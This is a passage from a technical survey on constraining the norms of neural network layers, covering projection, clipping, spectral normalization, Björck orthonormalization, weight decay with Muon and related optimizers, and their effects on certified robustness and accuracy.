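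The last line of the table uses a correction that is easy here but has no simple formula for the spectral norm. If hᵢ is Adam's running estimate of the size of weight i's gradients, the threshold for that weight becomes τ/hᵢ, with a single τ chosen to bring the row's sum to c, so weights with large gradients shrink less. This projection is a form of the continuous quadratic knapsack problem, for which *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem* develops fast algorithms.

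Projecting the rows can increase the spectral norm, whereas rescaling them by factors of at most 1 never does, so a layer that must also satisfy an l2 limit needs a check after projection. For example, with c = 1, projecting the rows (0.375, −0.125, 0.375, 0.375) and (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0) raises the spectral norm from 0.791 to 0.792.

### Why projection produces zeros

Projection sets every weight smaller than the threshold to exactly zero. If the example row had a limit of 0.8 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.35 and the result would be (0.55, 0.25, 0). Statisticians use l1 constraints to produce these zeros, and *Efficient Euclidean Projections in Linear Time* gives the Lasso, a regression method that selects a few useful variables, as a well-known example.

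Repeated l1 projection sets small weights to zero unless the loss gradient restores them. Suppose each optimizer step adds 0.01 to the first weight of (0.633, 0.333, −0.033) and leaves the others unchanged. Each projection then reduces the magnitude of all three weights by 0.0033, so the last weight reaches zero after ten steps. Rescaling after each step instead would only shrink it to −0.030.

The effect is strongest at the start of training. Suppose a row has 1,024 weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/1,024, a common way to initialize a layer. Its l1 norm is about 25.5, and projecting it to norm 1 leaves only about 80 weights nonzero. Rescaling it to the same norm keeps all 1,024, but at an average magnitude of 0.001. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the output's standard deviation is about 0.15 after projection and 0.04 after rescaling. Projection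 preserves more of the signal, but it cuts 92% of the connections before the network has learned anything. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later optimizer step moves it by more than the threshold.

### Convolutions and batch normalization

The l∞ norm of a convolution adds up the filter weights that feed one output channel, so one collects those weights into a vector for each output channel, projects the vector onto the l1 ball, and puts the weights back. For the l1 norm, each vector holds the weights that leave one input channel. A layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3×3 filters has 128 vectors of 576 weights for l∞, or 64 vectors of 1,152 weights for l1.

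With circular padding and stride 1, this gives the nearest matrix to the full matrix W, not just the nearest kernel. The rows of W for one output channel hold the same weights in different orders, so they all get the same threshold. Thresholding never turns a zero into a nonzero weight, so the filters keep their size, whereas clipping singular values can spread a filter across the whole image.

Batch normalization is also easier to handle in l∞. Once its statistics are fixed, it multiplies output channel i by sᵢ = γᵢ/√Varᵢ, and so scales the absolute sum of row i by |sᵢ|. The norm of the convolution and batch normalization together is exactly the largest of these scaled sums. To limit this combined norm to c, one can project row i to radius c/|sᵢ| instead of limiting the two layers separately. Here too, the weights need one last correction when the statistics are final.

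### Clipping every weight

Weight clipping is a simpler method that replaces any weight above a with a and any weight below −a with −a. A row with n inputs then has an absolute sum of at most na, so clipping bounds the l∞ norm. This bound can be much larger than a. With 512 inputs and a = 0.01, a row's absolute sum can reach 5.12, and the product of the norms of three such layers can reach about 134. Guaranteeing a norm of at most 1 with 512 inputs requires a to be at most 1/512, or about 0.002.

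That limit excludes most of the rows that an l∞ norm of 1 allows. A row whose only nonzero weight is 1 has an l1 norm of 1, but clipping would reduce that weight to 0.002. No clipped row can have a Euclidean length above 1/√512, or about 0.044, so signals with independent entries shrink greatly at every layer. *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (2025) builds the same kind of limit into a reparameterization. It keeps a weighted l1 norm below a by keeping each of n entries within a/n of zero, adjusted for the entry's weight in the norm. It also mentions small or vanishing gradients as a possible problem in large, deep networks.

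Pethick compared clipping with other limits on an artificial task with ten classes, using l2 certificates computed from the trained weights. At 70% accuracy, the median certified radius was 1.6 times as large with Muon and a spectral limit as with Adam and a limit on each weight. Adam could fit the task only when its limit was far looser than the one met by the network that generated the labels. The optimizers differed as well as the limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

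### Matching the norm to the perturbation

The norm should match the perturbation that the certificate is meant to cover. For images, *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes l∞ as the usual norm of interest. A certificate in one norm implies one in another, but often with a much smaller radius. For an input with d entries, a certified radius r converts as follows:

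| Certificate | Radius in l1 | Radius in l2 | Radius in l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| l2 | r | r | r/√d |
| l∞ | r | r | r |

The factor √d appears because changing all d entries by ε gives a perturbation with l∞ norm ε but l2 norm ε√d. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 entries, so √d is about 55. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l2 radius of 0.5 becomes an l∞ radius of 0.009, or a little over 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

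This conversion can make the certified radius smaller than necessary, by a factor that depends on the weights. For example, a two-class classifier might use a weighted sum of the pixels as one class's score and zero as the other's. If all 3,072 weights are equal, the sum's l∞ norm is 55 times its l2 norm, so a direct l∞ certificate is no better than the converted one. If only one weight is nonzero, the two norms are equal, and conversion makes the radius 55 times smaller than necessary. Training under an l∞ limit, unlike training under an l2 limit, favors such concentrated weights.

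For a network already trained in l2, converting the final radius to l∞ once is often better than multiplying the layers' l∞ norms. An orthogonal matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can have an l∞ norm of 32, so the product for three such layers could be 32,768. Converting the l2 radius for a 32×32 color image shrinks it by a factor of only 55.

The norm can also change from layer to layer if each layer's output norm matches the next layer's input norm. The largest Euclidean row length of a weight matrix bounds how much the output can change in l∞ per unit of input change in l2. The largest Euclidean column length bounds the output change in l2 per unit of input change in l1. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) describes optimizers that use scaled versions of these norms, with column lengths for the input layer and row lengths for the output layer.

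Several recent optimizers, including Pethick's, also limit the Euclidean length of each row, but this is not the same as limiting the l∞ operator norm, which is the largest absolute row sum. A row of 100 weights, each equal to 0.1, has a Euclidean length of 1 but an absolute sum of 10.

One inequality links all three operator norms:

‖W‖₂² ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞

To prove the bound, let v be the direction that W stretches most in l2, so that WᵀWv = σ₁²v. Taking the l1 norm of both sides gives σ₁²‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖Wᵀ‖₁‖W‖₁‖v‖₁, and ‖Wᵀ‖₁ equals ‖W‖∞ because transposing swaps rows and columns. For the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), the bound is √(4 × 7) = 5.29, close to the true value of 5. The bound can be loose, and for the orthogonal matrix above it is 32 instead of 1. But computing it requires no iteration, and if all row and column sums are at most c, the layer's l1, l2 and l∞ norms are all at most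 c.

For accuracy on new data, where there is no particular perturbation to match, Gouk and colleagues found no norm that was consistently best.

### ReLU networks under an l∞ limit

A norm limit also restricts which functions a network can represent. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) showed that the restriction is severe for ReLU networks with a limited l∞ product bound. Its example is the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1 in separate rows, so its l∞ norm is 1. The second layer adds the two terms, so its norm is 2. The product bound is therefore 2, and the paper proved that no ReLU network that computes |x| has a smaller one.

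The proof takes a line through the network's inputs and adds up the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope along it, plus the absolute slope at each end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, for a total of 4. An input that varies along the line with slope at most 1 has a total of at most 2. ReLU can't increase the total, and a linear layer can multiply the largest total by at most its l∞ norm. A network with product bound k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so |x| requires k ≥ 2.

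The same argument gives larger gaps for functions that turn more often. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has a total of 22, so its product bound is at least 11. Any certificate based on that bound is therefore at least 11 times smaller than one based on the true Lipschitz constant.

Huster and colleagues extend their conclusion to l2 by stating that ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞, which is false in general. For example, a column with entries 1 and 1 has an l∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. Anil and colleagues prove a different limitation for l2, that a ReLU network must be linear if every layer has spectral norm at most 1 and the output's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Such a network also cannot represent |x|.

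The data allow much better certificates than these networks achieve. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were at least 0.98 away in l∞ from the nearest image of a different digit. A suitable function could therefore certify a radius of 0.49 for those images, though it might work poorly on new ones. When they trained two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on the product bound, the certified radii were far smaller. Raising the penalty lowered accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates, on both training and test images. In deeper networks, the l∞ penalty was hard to optimize.

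### Sorting instead of ReLU

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, returns the larger number and then the smaller. Sorting has Lipschitz constant 1 in all three norms and keeps every value, whereas ReLU sets negative values to zero. A network with MaxMin can easily compute the absolute value with a product bound of 1. The first layer produces x and −x, MaxMin sorts them into |x| and −|x|, and the last layer keeps |x|.

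They proved that MaxMin networks whose layers all have l∞ norm 1 can approximate any function with an l∞ Lipschitz constant of 1, as closely as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof has three parts:

- A single linear layer can match any two values at any two points, if the values differ by no more than the points' distance.
- If two networks meet the limit, another can compute the larger or the smaller of their outputs. It runs both side by side and ends with MaxMin. Stacking their weight matrices leaves every row sum unchanged, so the l∞ norm stays at 1.
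- A variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation, shows that these two properties are enough.

The middle step fails in l2, where stacking two matrices of norm 1 can give a norm of √2. Anil and colleagues left the l2 case open, but in practice they found no function that MaxMin networks with l2 limits failed to approximate. The theorem also covers l2 perturbations if the first layer limits the Euclidean length of each row and the remaining layers keep their l∞ limits.

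Brau and colleagues write that such theorems exist only for networks with a single output, but they overlook an extension in the same paper that covers several outputs in l∞ and therefore classifiers with one score per class. They also report a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any function with that constant. This proof is compatible with Huster and colleagues' result, because that result concerns plain chains of layers and the product of their norms.

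None of these theorems says how large a network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

### The MNIST experiment

Anil and colleagues tested l∞ projection on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They set the Lipschitz bound L to 1,000. A large L does not by itself weaken a certificate, which depends only on the margin divided by L. They therefore trained for margins M of 100 or 300, using a loss that penalizes any smaller margin. An image that reaches the target margin has a certified l∞ radius of M/(2L), which is 0.05 for M = 100 and 0.15 for M = 300.

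For comparison, they trained other networks on adversarial examples made with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps to increase the loss. The table shows error rates in percent, with PGD also used for the test attacks:

| Network | Unperturbed | Perturbation 0.1 | Perturbation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 1.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| l∞ limit, margin 100, ReLU | 6.2 | 89.7 | 100.0 |
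| l∞ limit, margin 100, MaxMin | 1.9 | 44.4 | 99.8 |
| l∞ limit, margin 300, ReLU | 16.9 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| l∞ limit, margin 300, MaxMin | 5.3 | 24.4 | 77.7 |
| Adversarial training at 0.15 | 1.36 | 15.1 | 99.7 |

MaxMin cut the error on unperturbed images by about two thirds at both margins, which fits the theory that ReLU leaves much of the allowed Lipschitz bound unused. Adversarial training gave lower errors on unperturbed images and under perturbations of size 0.1, but the MaxMin network with the larger margin did better at 0.3. Anil and colleagues note that adversarial training needs large networks and would probably have done better with a larger one.

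The l∞ limit increased the error even without a required margin. In a separate MNIST test with MaxMin, a network with this limit had an error of 2.28%, compared with 1.47% for an ordinary network and 1.25% for one with orthonormal weight matrices, which meet an l2 limit of 1. Anil and colleagues found that l2 limits often made networks easier to train.

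## Layers and optimizers that keep the bound without a separate projection

Projection moves weights back into the allowed set after an optimizer step has taken them out of it. A layer can instead compute its weights with a formula whose output always meets the limit. Alternatively, an optimizer can take steps of a known maximum size, so that ordinary weight decay is enough to bound the norm.

### Spectral normalization

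Spectral normalization stores a free matrix V and computes the layer's weights from it each time the network runs:

W = cV/σ₁(V)

Newhouse and colleagues trace the method to 2018 work by Miyato and colleagues on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The formula resembles rescaling but leaves V itself alone. The optimizer updates V with a gradient that takes the division into account. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and c = 1, the gradient with respect to V is

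(G − ⟨G, W⟩uvᵀ)/σ₁(V)

Here u and v are V's top singular vectors, and ⟨G, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Multiplying V by a positive number doesn't change W, so this gradient has no component along V. It therefore doesn't push the weights against the limit, and no such push builds up in the momentum. Spectral normalization also avoids the mismatch between Adam and rescaling. In the earlier example with loss −2w₁ − w₂, Adam with rescaling ended at (0.707, 0.707), while Adam with spectral normalization settles at (0.894, 0.447), the best allowed weights.

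However, V can grow during training, because each plain gradient step is perpendicular to V and so increases its Frobenius norm. The resulting change in W is proportional to η/σ₁(V)², so if V doubles in size, the layer learns at a quarter of the speed. Weight decay on V counteracts this growth without changing W.

As with rescaling, W is certain to meet the limit only if the divisor is at least σ₁(V), and a power iteration estimate can be too low. The formula also scales up layers whose norm is below c, unless V is divided by max(1, σ₁(V)/c) instead, as in Gouk and colleagues' rescaling.

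### Björck orthonormalization

Anil and colleagues go further and bring every singular value to 1. They start from A₀ = V and repeat a formula that Björck and Bowie published in 1971:

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ(I + ½Qₖ + ⅜Qₖ² + …), with Qₖ = I − AₖᵀAₖ

The series stops after a chosen power p of Qₖ. With p = 1, each iteration maps a singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, as the simplest Newton–Schulz iteration does. With p = 2, each iteration takes more computation but brings σ closer to 1, mapping 0.5 to 0.793 rather than the 0.688 that p = 1 gives.

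The network runs these iterations in every forward pass, and the optimizer differentiates through them to update V. Parseval training instead takes one very small step toward orthogonality after each optimizer step. Anil and colleagues used 2 or 3 iterations during training and 15 or more at the end, and found that this did not hurt classification. The final weights can then replace V, so the deployed network needs no extra computation. As with projection, reported accuracy should be measured with the final weights.

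With p = 1, meeting the norm bound takes far fewer iterations than reaching orthonormality. The expression 1.5σ − 0.5σ³ has a maximum of 1 at σ = 1 and doesn't fall below −1 until σ exceeds 2, so if V has norm at most 2, a single iteration gives a norm of at most 1, up to rounding error. The remaining iterations only raise the smaller singular values. A single iteration doesn't guarantee the bound with p = 2, which turns a singular value of 1.2 into 1.023.

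One iteration with p = 1 can therefore correct a spectral normalization that underestimated the norm. For example, it reduces a norm of 1.05 to at most 1, although it also raises the matrix's smaller singular values.

To make sure the iterations converge, Anil and colleagues first divide V by an upper bound on its norm, such as √m times its largest absolute row sum, where m is the number of rows. The bound √(‖V‖₁‖V‖∞) is always at least as tight. Dividing by a loose bound makes the singular values small, which slows convergence. A singular value that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.33 after three iterations and 0.998 after eight. Anil and colleagues therefore also suggest dividing by the spectral norm first.

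For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, three iterations of the ordinary version took 0.059 seconds. A version that multiplies matrices only by vectors took 0.0011 seconds, but the number of products triples with each iteration, so ten iterations took 2.88 seconds, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary version.

### Why small singular values matter

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that samples from one must move to match the other. It also equals the largest gap between a function's average values on the two distributions, among functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Any network that meets this limit gives a lower bound on the distance, so a higher estimate is closer to the true value.

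Anil and colleagues trained a GAN on each of two image sets and froze its generator. They then trained separate networks, with three layers of 720 units, to estimate the distance between real and generated images:

| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalization | MNIST, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral normalization | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
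| GroupSort, groups of nine | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Björck gave higher estimates in every case. Underestimated norms can't explain the difference, because they would let the spectrally normalized networks exceed the limit, which would raise those networks' estimates.

The best function for this task has slope 1 almost everywhere, so layers must not shrink the gradient during backpropagation. If the gradient passes through three layers in directions with singular value 0.6, only 0.216 of its length remains. Spectral normalization allows every singular value to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that training rarely produces this. A matrix with orthonormal rows preserves the gradient's length. ReLU can still shrink the gradient, which is why ReLU with Björck does only about as well on MNIST as MaxMin with spectral normalization.

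Anil and colleagues also proved that if a network with l2 layer norms of at most 1 has slope 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices can be made orthonormal, with all singular values equal to 1, without changing its output.

However, a classifier may not need slope 1 everywhere. Newhouse and colleagues cite Miyato and colleagues' objection that pushing all singular values toward 1 limits the information the spectrum can hold. For example, a square orthogonal layer can't suppress an irrelevant direction in its input.

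For convolutions, Björck has the same limitation as the Parseval penalty, since an orthonormal reshaped kernel does not make the layer orthonormal.

### Weight decay as a hard limit

Weight decay can enforce a fixed limit if the optimizer's updates have a known maximum size. Suppose each step is

W ← (1 − ηκ)W − ηU

where the update U has spectral norm at most 1 and ηκ is at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the new norm is at most (1 − ηκ)‖W‖₂ + η. Subtracting 1/κ gives

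‖W_new‖₂ − 1/κ ≤ (1 − ηκ)(‖W‖₂ − 1/κ)

If the norm starts at or below 1/κ, it stays there. If it starts above 1/κ, each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηκ. A target bound of c therefore requires κ = 1/c.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves this inequality for any norm. If the updates have norm at most b, the ceiling is b/κ. Muon's updates have bounded spectral norm because it replaces every nonzero singular value of its momentum matrix with 1.

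It is best to start a layer inside the limit, because the guaranteed bound for a layer that starts outside approaches the limit but never reaches it. With a limit of κ = 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.02, a layer that starts at norm 3 is guaranteed to be below 1.27 after 100 steps and at most about 1.0001 after 500. A falling learning rate slows the approach.

The usual settings for weight decay give loose bounds. With κ = 0.1, the bound is 10 per layer, and the product of the bounds over twenty layers is 10²⁰. Scaling up the update raises each layer's bound by the same factor. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo et al., 2026) lists 0.2√max(m, n) as a common scaling factor for an m×n matrix. For a 1,024×4,096 matrix this factor is 12.8, which raises the bound at κ = 0.1 from 10 to 128.

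Chen and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the loss and the learning rate, that Muon with weight decay converges to a point satisfying the standard first-order conditions for minimizing the loss subject to ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1/κ. So if the solution lies inside the limit, the decay does not pull it toward zero.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang with showing that the method is exactly a stochastic version of Frank–Wolfe, a classical algorithm for constrained problems. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηκ of the way toward a matrix on the boundary of the allowed set. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* explains the optimizer Scion the same way. The ratio of the update's scale to the weight decay sets the size of the allowed set, and the decay term sets how far each step goes.

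A learning rate schedule leaves the limit unchanged if it multiplies both the update and the weight decay term. If the code subtracts κW without multiplying it by the learning rate η, the limit is η/κ and falls as the learning rate falls.

### The same decay under SGD and AdamW

In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update U is the gradient, which has no maximum size known in advance. Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, give a bound that depends on the largest update during training, so the limit can be calculated afterward but not chosen beforehand.

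The one-weight loss from the discussion of penalties shows the difference. For a single weight, Muon's update is simply 1 or −1, and the two optimizers settle here:

| Loss without decay is lowest at | κ | Muon's ceiling | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.4 | 3 |

Under SGD, weight decay acts exactly like the squared norm penalty, so it shifts the solution even when the solution is well within the limit. Muon reaches the ceiling in the first two cases. In the third, the ceiling doesn't affect the solution, which makes small oscillations around 3.

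Gradient clipping also bounds the weights' spectral norm under SGD. Scaling any gradient whose Frobenius norm exceeds τ down to norm τ keeps the update's spectral norm at most τ, so the bound on the weights is τ/κ. Momentum that sums past gradients with a coefficient of 0.9 raises this bound to 10τ/κ.

AdamW, which is Adam with this form of weight decay, limits the size of each entry of the update. The entries are usually around 1 or smaller. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the running averages, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no entry can exceed about 7.3. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xie and Li that AdamW converges to solutions of a problem with an l∞ constraint. This constraint limits the largest single weight, not the l∞ operator norm.

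Limiting the size of a matrix's entries bounds its spectral norm only loosely. Jiang and colleagues note that an m×n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a spectral norm between √max(m, n) and √(mn). For a 1,024×1,024 matrix, this range is 32 to 1,024. Guaranteeing a spectral norm of 1 with such updates would require κ = 1,024. Even at a learning rate η of 0.001, ηκ would then be above 1, and the decay would wipe out the weights at every step.

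The inequality from Chen and colleagues also suggests a way to limit the l∞ operator norm. Dividing each row of the update by the sum of its absolute values gives the update a norm of 1, and weight decay then keeps the layer's norm at or below 1/κ. The inequality doesn't show that such an optimizer would train well.

### When Muon's updates exceed their limit

Muon approximates the matrix sign with a polynomial. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the norm of its update stays within the learning rate only if this polynomial never exceeds 1. The cubic 1.5σ − 0.5σ³ meets this condition but converges slowly. Muon's original implementation uses 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵, which converges faster but can exceed 1. For example, it maps a singular value of 0.55 to 1.20.

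If the norm of an update can reach 1.2, the bound on each layer's norm rises from 1/κ to 1.2/κ. Over twenty layers, the product of these bounds is 38 times larger than intended. Newhouse and colleagues avoided this by choosing a polynomial that stays at or below 1. Dividing the update by the polynomial's maximum also works.

### Spectral soft cap

Weight decay removes the same fraction of every singular value, although only the largest ones threaten the limit. The spectral soft cap of Newhouse and colleagues acts mainly on the largest. After each Muon step, it applies two polynomials to the singular values:

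p₁(x) = x − αx³, then p₂(x) = x + αx³

For a weight matrix, p₁ is W − αWWᵀW, so the cap needs only matrix products. The cubic terms cancel when the two are combined:

p₂(p₁(x)) = x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹

The strength α depends on the learning rate. If the norm starts at or below c, then after weight decay and a Muon step it is at most k = c(1 − ηκ) + η. The cap has to return k to c, so α is the smallest nonnegative solution of

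3k⁵α² − 3k⁷α³ + k⁹α⁴ = k − c

Newhouse and colleagues prove that there is always an α that keeps the norm from exceeding c, provided the norm starts within that limit. Unlike the hard cap, the soft cap allows for its own inexactness through the choice of α.

Take c = 1, η = 0.05 and no weight decay. Then k is 1.05 and α is about 0.122. The table compares the cap with weight decay at κ = 1, which has the same ceiling, and shows how much each removes from a singular value:

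| Singular value | Removed by soft cap | Removed by weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| 1.05 | 0.050 | 0.0525 |

For small learning rates, the cap removes about η(x/c)⁵ from a singular value x, while weight decay with the same ceiling removes ηx/c. Both amounts fall in proportion to the learning rate, so the cap's effect on small singular values doesn't build up late in training.

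Solving for α at k alone is enough only if p₂(p₁(x)) increases throughout the range from 0 to k. Without weight decay, this holds for η up to about 0.31c, far above ordinary learning rates. At larger η, a smaller singular value can end up above the limit. For example, with c = 1 and η = 1, the equation gives α of about 0.1375, which maps a singular value of 1.56 to 1.19.

The cap is also based on the worst case, in which every update aligns with the directions of the largest singular values. Newhouse and colleagues note that updates may be less aligned near the end of training, and the norm then shrinks slightly below c.

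### Bounded updates for other optimizers

Jiang and colleagues' SPECTRA extends the weight decay argument to optimizers such as AdamW by clipping the singular values of the update rather than those of the weights. With clipping threshold τ and scaling factor s, the update has spectral norm at most sτ, so weight decay with coefficient κ keeps the layer's spectral norm at or below sτ/κ.

Unlike Muon, SPECTRA leaves small singular values of the update small, so weight decay still acts as a penalty inside the limit. In the one-weight example, SGD with updates clipped to 1 settles at 1 in the first two rows, as Muon does, but at 2.4 in the third, as plain SGD does. More generally, Jiang and colleagues prove that SGD with momentum and exact clipping is a Frank–Wolfe algorithm for minimizing the loss plus (κ/2s)‖W‖_F², subject to the spectral limit.

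In practice, SPECTRA approximates the clipping with Newton–Schulz iterations. As with Muon, the stated bound holds only if the approximate update stays within its own norm limit.

### Staying on a surface

Weight decay allows any norm up to the ceiling. Xie and colleagues' Spectral Sphere Optimizer instead aims to hold each hidden matrix at one spectral norm, R. For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, R is √(d_out/d_in) times a constant. Each step works as follows:

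1. Estimate the top singular value σ₁ and its vectors u and v with power iteration.
2. Multiply the weights by R/σ₁.
3. Search for a number μ such that msign(M + μuvᵀ) has no component along uvᵀ, where M is the momentum.
4. Subtract ηR times this matrix from the weights.

The search makes the update tangent to the set of matrices with norm R, so the top singular value stays the same to first order. Xie and colleagues drop weight decay for these matrices because the rescaling already limits their norms. They also test a simpler variant, MuonSphere, which skips the search by setting μ to zero.

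The tangent condition constrains only the top singular value. With R = 1 and η = 0.05, a step from diag(1, 0.99) can raise the second singular value to 1.04. The next step's rescaling would correct this, but no rescaling follows the last update of training, so the finished weights need one more, using an upper bound on the norm instead of a power iteration estimate.

Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds* describes manifold Muon, which keeps every singular value of a weight matrix W at 1. For a matrix with at least as many rows as columns, this means WᵀW = I. At each step, an inner optimization loop approximates the best update A that satisfies AᵀW + WᵀA = 0 and has spectral norm at most η. The optimizer then adds A to the weights and replaces the result with its matrix sign.

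The last correction is small if A satisfies the tangent condition. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

(W + A)ᵀ(W + A) = I + AᵀA

so no singular value exceeds √(1 + η²), or 1.00125 for η = 0.05. Even if the inner loop stops early, the norm is at most 1 + η. One iteration of the cubic from Björck's method then brings it back to 1 or below, up to rounding error.

Thinking Machines tested manifold Muon on a small network trained for three passes through CIFAR-10. Manifold Muon reached higher training and test accuracy than AdamW, but each step took longer. The final singular values were close to 1 in the layer that Thinking Machines showed.

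### Controlling row lengths

Without weight decay, nothing in Muon stops a layer's norm from growing by up to η at every step. Lion and colleagues looked for the source of this growth by splitting the spectral norm into two factors:

‖W‖₂² = (length of the longest row)² × a

The factor *a* measures how much the rows point in the same directions. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular, and at most the number of rows. In a language model with 500 million parameters, the row lengths grew together with the spectral norm, while the factor *a* rose briefly and then stayed bounded. Fixing the row lengths at their initial values stopped the steady growth of the spectral norm.

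Their optimizer, Muown, therefore treats the row lengths as separate variables, updating them with Adam and the rows' directions with Muon. This avoided the upward drift in their experiments, but it sets no ceiling, because the row lengths can still change and a can still rise. Even with every row length fixed at 1, a layer with 1,024 rows could have a spectral norm of 32 if all the rows were the same.

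Pethick uses row lengths for a different purpose, to bound SwiGLU blocks, which are common in language models. Such a block multiplies the output of one matrix, entry by entry, by a smooth function of another matrix's output. A change in the input alters both factors. The spectral norm limits how much one factor changes and, if the input's length is limited, the longest row limits how large any entry of the other can be. The block therefore needs a normalization layer before it. Pethick's optimizer, Sparrow, constrains the spectral norm and row lengths of both matrices, but only the row lengths for the gates in attention layers.

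## What each method costs and delivers in experiments

Gouk and colleagues trained the same image networks with a penalty on the layers' spectral norms and with rescaling in each of the three norms. They measured accuracy on new images but not certified radii, so their results show how well each method works as a regularizer.

### Accuracy with a penalty and with rescaling

In the 2018 preprint by Gouk and colleagues, a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 reached 87.30% with the penalty, 88.98% with l2 rescaling and 88.39% with neither. The 2021 journal version supersedes these figures. It uses batch normalization in every network and gives averages over five runs, or over ten separate subsets for SINS-10, a collection of ImageNet photos with only 9,000 training images per subset. The table shows accuracy in percent:

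| Images | Network | Neither | Penalty | l1 rescaling | l2 rescaling | l∞ rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 90.43 | 90.14 | 92.48 | 92.57 | 91.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual | 95.13 | 95.21 | 95.34 | 95.32 | 95.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 65.46 | 65.32 | 69.59 | 68.25 | 69.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual | 77.94 | 77.93 | 78.16 | 79.00 | 79.39 |
| House numbers | VGG | 96.90 | 96.88 | 97.17 | 96.94 | 97.35 |
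| House numbers | Wide residual | 97.97 | 98.02 | 98.00 | 97.93 | 98.03 |
| SINS-10 | VGG | 63.73 | 63.81 | 71.24 | 69.96 | 70.92 |
| SINS-10 | Wide residual | 68.26 | 76.85 | 72.85 | 75.89 | 74.09 |

In the VGG networks, rescaling beat the penalty on every data set and in every norm, by at least six percentage points on SINS-10. In the wide residual networks, the methods were within 1.5 points of each other on the first three data sets, and the penalty did best on SINS-10. Its lead over l2 rescaling was one point, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.0 points, so this is weak evidence that the penalty is better. The penalty also did well when the wide residual networks were trained on only a small part of CIFAR-10, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

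The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a penalty with rescaling, because the methods differed in two other ways. The penalty, which follows Yoshida and Miyato, uses the norm of the reshaped kernel, which can be well below the layer's norm. Rescaling also limited the batch normalization layers, while the penalty acted only on the weight matrices, so batch normalization could offset its effect. Either difference could account for part of the VGG results.

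The preprint also reports that wide residual networks trained with the penalty failed to converge on house numbers, where accuracy was 9.09%. The same combination reached 98.02% in the journal version, so the earlier settings probably caused the failure.

Training time depended more on the norm than on the choice between a penalty and rescaling. An epoch of VGG19 on CIFAR-10 took 40 seconds without either, 42 with l1 or l∞ rescaling, 48 with the penalty and 52 with l2 rescaling.

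Rescaling needs careful tuning too. In the CIFAR-100 tests, accuracy dropped sharply when the limit was slightly below the best value, and declined slowly toward that of an unregularized network as the limit rose above it. The best limits varied so much between data sets, networks and norms that Gouk and colleagues could not recommend a typical range. They also tried penalizing the product of the layer norms directly, but found deep networks difficult to train that way.

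On eight of ten tabular data sets, l∞ rescaling gave the highest average accuracy. These tests did not include the penalty, and the advantage over ordinary training was not statistically significant.

A norm limit that improves accuracy can be far too loose to certify robustness. One VGG19 network in the preprint limited each layer's l2 norm to 4. Even if all nineteen layers met that limit, the product of their norms could reach 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion, and certifying an l2 radius of 0.1 would require a margin of about 39 billion. Some layers also exceeded 4 because training used a single round of power iteration. Gouk and colleagues recommend l1 or l∞ when the limit must be guaranteed, though rescaling by an upper bound on the spectral norm also guarantees it in l2.

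### Loss against the Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues measured both the bound and the loss for about 1,600 small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers trained on Shakespeare's text. They varied the optimizer, the method of limiting the norms, the learning rate and the strength of the limit.

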